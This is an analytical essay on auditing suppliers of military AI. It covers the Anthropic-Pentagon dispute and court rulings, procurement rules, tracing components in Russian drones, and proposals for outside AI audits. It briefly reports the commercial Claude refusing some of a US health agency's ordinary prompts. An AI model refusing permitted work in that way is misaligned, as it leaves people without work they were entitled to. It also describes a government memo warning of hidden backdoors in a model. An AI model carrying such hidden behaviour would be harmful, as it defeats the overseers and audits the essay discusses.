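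Khotcholava (2026) also argues that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour, because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. The paper, *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, was written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Four possible auditors

An auditor checking whether the anti-tank munition might also attack farm trailers would need the training images, the full test results and the finished weapon. The auditor would also need some way to delay the weapon if the audit found that risk. Four kinds of organisation could try to do this job.

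| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying ministry | The weapon, its own trials, and the supplier files its contract covers | Weak, because it wants the weapon | Strong: it can reject the weapon or exclude the supplier |
| Main contractor | Its own files and those its subcontractors agree to share | Weakest, because it would be judging its own product | Moderate: it can replace a subcontractor, at the price of delay |
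| Independent third party | Whatever a law or contract grants | Potentially strong, but weaker if the supplier chooses and pays it | None, unless a sale depends on its approval |
| International body | Only what states agree to show | Strong towards any one supplier, but states would set its mandate | None without a treaty |

The buying ministry is the most practical auditor, and some ministries already do part of the work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the US Department of Defense, which the court calls the Department of War, checks language models from the AI company Anthropic. Before a new model goes into operational use, the department and outside cloud companies test its security. They also give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers.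 Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

A defense ministry has a conflict of interest when it audits its suppliers, because the officials who would have to delay a munition are often the ones who promised it to the army. A congressional or parliamentary watchdog could partly correct for this, since its staff can get security clearances but don't answer to the minister. One such watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

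The main contractor may have better access than the ministry to smaller suppliers, because it signs their contracts. Anthropic supplied the department's dedicated models through partner companies' platforms, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Under such an arrangement, a ministry may have no direct right to question whoever made the model. But a contractor that finds a fault in a subcontractor's images two weeks before a delivery date has to choose between reporting the fault and getting paid on time.

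An independent auditor would not face that choice, though one hired by a supplier has a reason to keep the client happy. A ministry could reduce that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and charging the supplier for the work. It could also give the auditor real power by refusing to buy anything the auditor has not approved.

No international body has a mandate to audit military AI suppliers, and Turkey's objection in September to any duty to share source code or training data suggests that some states would oppose such a mandate. States might more easily accept depositing a digital fingerprint of each model file they approve with an international office, which could not reconstruct the model from it. If a strike later caused a dispute, the state could show inspectors the file, and they could use the fingerprint to check that it was the approved version. They would still need evidence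 from the munition to know whether that version had carried out the attack.

### What a ministry's own rules tell it to request

A ministry can use its access only if its staff know what to ask for. Lugo and Davis traced a fictional targeting system and a flight planner through the Pentagon's software purchasing process to see what the rules would require a programme office to record. They reviewed about 20 instructions, strategies and guides, and rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit (a direct requirement, role or trigger), partial (relevant but too general to apply consistently) or absent.

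The rules cover testing explicitly and the other four concerns only partially. On data, they clearly direct an office to plan early for the rights it will need to use and modify a system, but they do not specify which records about the data it must obtain. An office could therefore buy the right to retrain the targeting software and find, two years later, that nobody had kept the labelling instructions. Lugo and Davis warn that retraining may then become infeasible.

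The rules covering the years after delivery support monitoring but only partly specify when worsening performance should lead to retraining. Guidance on human oversight exists, but the standard planning documents do not include it, and programmes do not have to follow it to pass a review. A programme office could therefore complete its paperwork for a targeting system without showing that officers would have the time and information to reject a bad recommendation.

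Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch within the purchasing process and more specific planning documents, rather than a separate system. Because they studied only the planning stage of invented projects, they cannot show that real programmes lack these records. Some offices may collect them without being told to. An auditor would still find it hard to criticise an office for lacking a document that no rule clearly required.

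### Classified uses and commercial secrets

Classification can exclude the people best able to find faults from auditing military AI. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a facility clearance to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An auditing firm might wait as long, and could need separate permission for each programme.

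Secrecy also limits what suppliers can see. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the department gives its models, or the risk scores that Claude Gov, the government version, assigns to those prompts. If officers kept getting wrong answers to one kind of question, the company would learn of it only if the department told it. A supplier could have a list of known faults while the army had a list of failures in the field, with nobody able to compare the two.

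A supplier may sell a ministry an AI model but refuse to explain how it made it, because training data and methods can be worth more to a competitor than the finished product. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and the scope of use. A ministry that asks for the training images only after a mistaken strike will have to negotiate for access that it could have made a condition of the sale.

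Commercial secrecy and military classification don't rule out an audit. An auditor can read a supplier's files in a locked room on the supplier's premises and take away only agreed findings. Officials can also remove locations and dates from test results before showing them to someone with a lower clearance. But someone has to check what they removed, because officials can use classification to hide bad test results from parliament as well as to keep a weapon's range from an enemy.

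### What chips from Russian drones reveal about tracing

Auditors of an army's own suppliers can demand cooperation, unlike investigators who examine captured weapons. The investigators' work therefore tests how far anyone can follow a supply chain without that power.

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, took apart Iranian-made drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. In 2022 it reported that more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories had made the drones' components, and that US-based companies had made 82 per cent of these. *Silicon Lifeline*, a 2022 report by the London think tank Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), listed at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems, including drones and missiles. It found that at least 80 of these were subject to American export controls. Many of the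 others were probably ordinary commercial parts.

The markings on a chip usually identify its manufacturer and type, and often its production batch, though sometimes somebody has scraped them off. From the batch, the manufacturer may be able to name the distributor that bought the chip. Later sales are much harder to trace because distributors sell to other traders, who may mix batches or hide the final customer. RUSI got further with the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone, using trade records that connected the drone's manufacturer with importers and foreign suppliers. Such records can show a route by which parts reached a factory, but they seldom prove which shipment contained the chip in a particular wreck.

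A ministry faces a milder form of this problem with its own weapons. It knows its main contractor and perhaps that company's suppliers, but may never have heard of the firm that labelled the photographs. Software can also be harder to trace than chips. A model downloaded and copied onto a munition doesn't go through customs, and the explosion may destroy the weapon's only copy. A contractor therefore needs to record where a model came from on obtaining it.

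### Civilian products in military systems

Most companies that make ordinary camera chips or maps have no reason to keep records fit for a weapons review. If a ministry demanded a full production history for every such part, many suppliers would probably refuse to sell to it. The ministry could reserve the strictest demands for parts that can change what the weapon strikes, and test the rest itself.

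General-purpose models are also harder to audit because products with the same name can behave differently. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, although a version tailored to government work existed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious, and Anthropic worked to resolve the problem. An auditor who saw only "Claude" on a component list could have tested the wrong version.

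The two versions also have different safeguards. The commercial version can detect some harmful activity and intervene, while the government version can only record risk scores. An audit of a civilian product may therefore reveal little about the military product derived from it.

### When the audit is older than the model

Acheson reports that a few participants at the January consultation worried that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted users to get new training and technical support when systems change. Continuous updates are also a problem for auditors. If an audit takes six months and a supplier releases a new model every two months, the army could be using a model three versions newer by the time the auditor's report appears.

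Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way developers patch conventional software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, which gives auditors a clear point at which to act.

A ministry could keep using an audited model until it had checked the next one, but the delay would sometimes lead to deaths when the enemy changes tactics every few weeks. It could instead divide the audit in two. Once a year, auditors could examine the supplier's procedures, such as who approves images and who reads test results, and they could run a fixed set of automated tests on every release. The yearly check would still apply after an update as long as the supplier had followed the procedures, and the tests would catch some of the faults that good procedures let through.

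### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers may also want a say in how an army uses their products. The clearest case so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over two clauses in Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, the company's terms for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to replace such limits with a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

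On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

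Anthropic bases its case on a developer's knowledge of its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the limits were based on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

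The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, an under secretary, said the company's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system.

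Both sides have a point, and it may help to distinguish warnings from bans. If a manufacturer knows that its munition fails in snow, it should tell the army, and an auditor should check that it did. Commanders can then decide whether to take the risk. A contract that forbids use in snow takes that decision away from them, even when the alternative is worse. But an army under pressure may ignore a warning, and a company that expects this has a reason to insist on a ban or refuse to sell.

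Anthropic's ban was weaker in practice than the argument over it suggests. The limits were only contractual, and the company could not enforce them through the technology or directly see how the department used its models. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have found out. Limits like these need an auditor with access to the army's records, and the supplier does not have that access.

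### Two courts, two statutes

The dispute produced two differing rulings. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and misused section 3252, a procurement law concerning the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court also stressed that the department remains free to choose another supplier.

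Anthropic had to bring a separate case in Washington because the department had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the appeals court there upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by that act (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks from new technology.

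Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's wording indicates a different kind of threat. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands. Neither ruling required Anthropic to drop its limits, so suppliers may still propose such limits and the government may still refuse to buy.

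The technical claim most relevant to auditors comes from a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation. In the California case, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

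If that concession is right, replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not remove the risk of hidden behaviour, and the department would need to examine the replacement just as closely. An independent auditor would first have asked why the department's own tests were not enough to find hidden biases, which the memorandum also did not explain.

The Washington ruling may also make suppliers less open. CCIA, an American technology industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that fears exclusion may hesitate to tell a ministry that its model is unfit for some task. Auditors depend on such admissions because outsiders can rarely find every weakness.

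### Models that a state can replace

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) take the dispute as evidence that armies should not depend on any one model. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are shared among models, which versions are in use, what limits apply, what the records contain, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken this control without meaning harm, for example by changing a model's behaviour in an update or withdrawing its service.

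Their remedy is to put software that the state owns between the model and the decision. In a command post it might work like this:

1. The supplier's model proposes that a vehicle at a certain place is a tank, in a standard format that any other model could also use.
2. The state's software checks the place against its own list of protected sites and sends doubtful cases to a more senior officer.
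3. An authorised officer accepts or rejects the proposal. The model cannot start an attack by itself.
4. The state's software records the model, its version, the rules that applied and what the officer did.

If the supplier withdrew, the army could connect another model and keep its rules and records. Being able to switch would also help a ministry audit its suppliers, because a supplier is much more likely to share test results with a customer that can leave than with one whose command posts would stop working without its model. The American armed forces' reported struggle to remove Claude suggests how little leverage a dependent customer has.

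But replacing a model is harder than replacing a battery. A new model makes different mistakes, so officers who knew that the old one confused tractors with tanks would have to learn the new one's weaknesses. An army that kept three models ready, and wanted evidence that each one's error rate was below 0.1 per cent, would need about 9,000 error-free trials rather than the 3,000 needed for one.

The state's records would show what the model proposed but not why, because Wei and Shu leave the supplier's model closed. They have run no experiments and withhold their design's internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot fully assess it. Their proposal also settles only who decides, so a government with complete control over its software could remove every limit on autonomous attacks, including those a cautious supplier would have insisted on.

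### What audits of AI companies could lend

Researchers have proposed outside audits of the companies that build the most capable civilian models, and some of their ideas would suit weapons. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors will miss too much if they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. They distinguish this "black-box" access from "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to its training data, documentation and internal test results.

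An auditor with black-box access to the munition's software could give it pictures and see how it labelled them, but would discover the problem with brushwood trailers only by thinking to test them. An auditor with the training images could notice that they included no farms. Access to the internal test results would have been the least technical form of access and the most useful for finding this fault, because the auditor could read the annex in which the tester had recorded 3 errors in 20.

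Auditors could also state how much confidence their work supports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels, from limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. A ministry could require a low level for route-planning software and a high one for anything that selects targets. Without such a scale, a two-day document check and a six-month inspection might both appear in a procurement file as "independently audited".

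Civilian auditors usually would not know where an army intends to use a weapon, what the enemy is doing to deceive it or how much time operators have. A ministry could have a commercial auditor examine the supplier's model, data and procedures, and a team with security clearances test the finished weapon. Both would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file so that anyone could confirm they had examined the same one.

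Faults could still arise between the two audits. If the contractor shrank the model to fit the munition's processor, the model's fingerprint would change, and the commercial auditor's findings might no longer apply. The ministry would have to give one person the job of comparing the two sets of results, along with the clearance to read both and the authority to stop the delivery.
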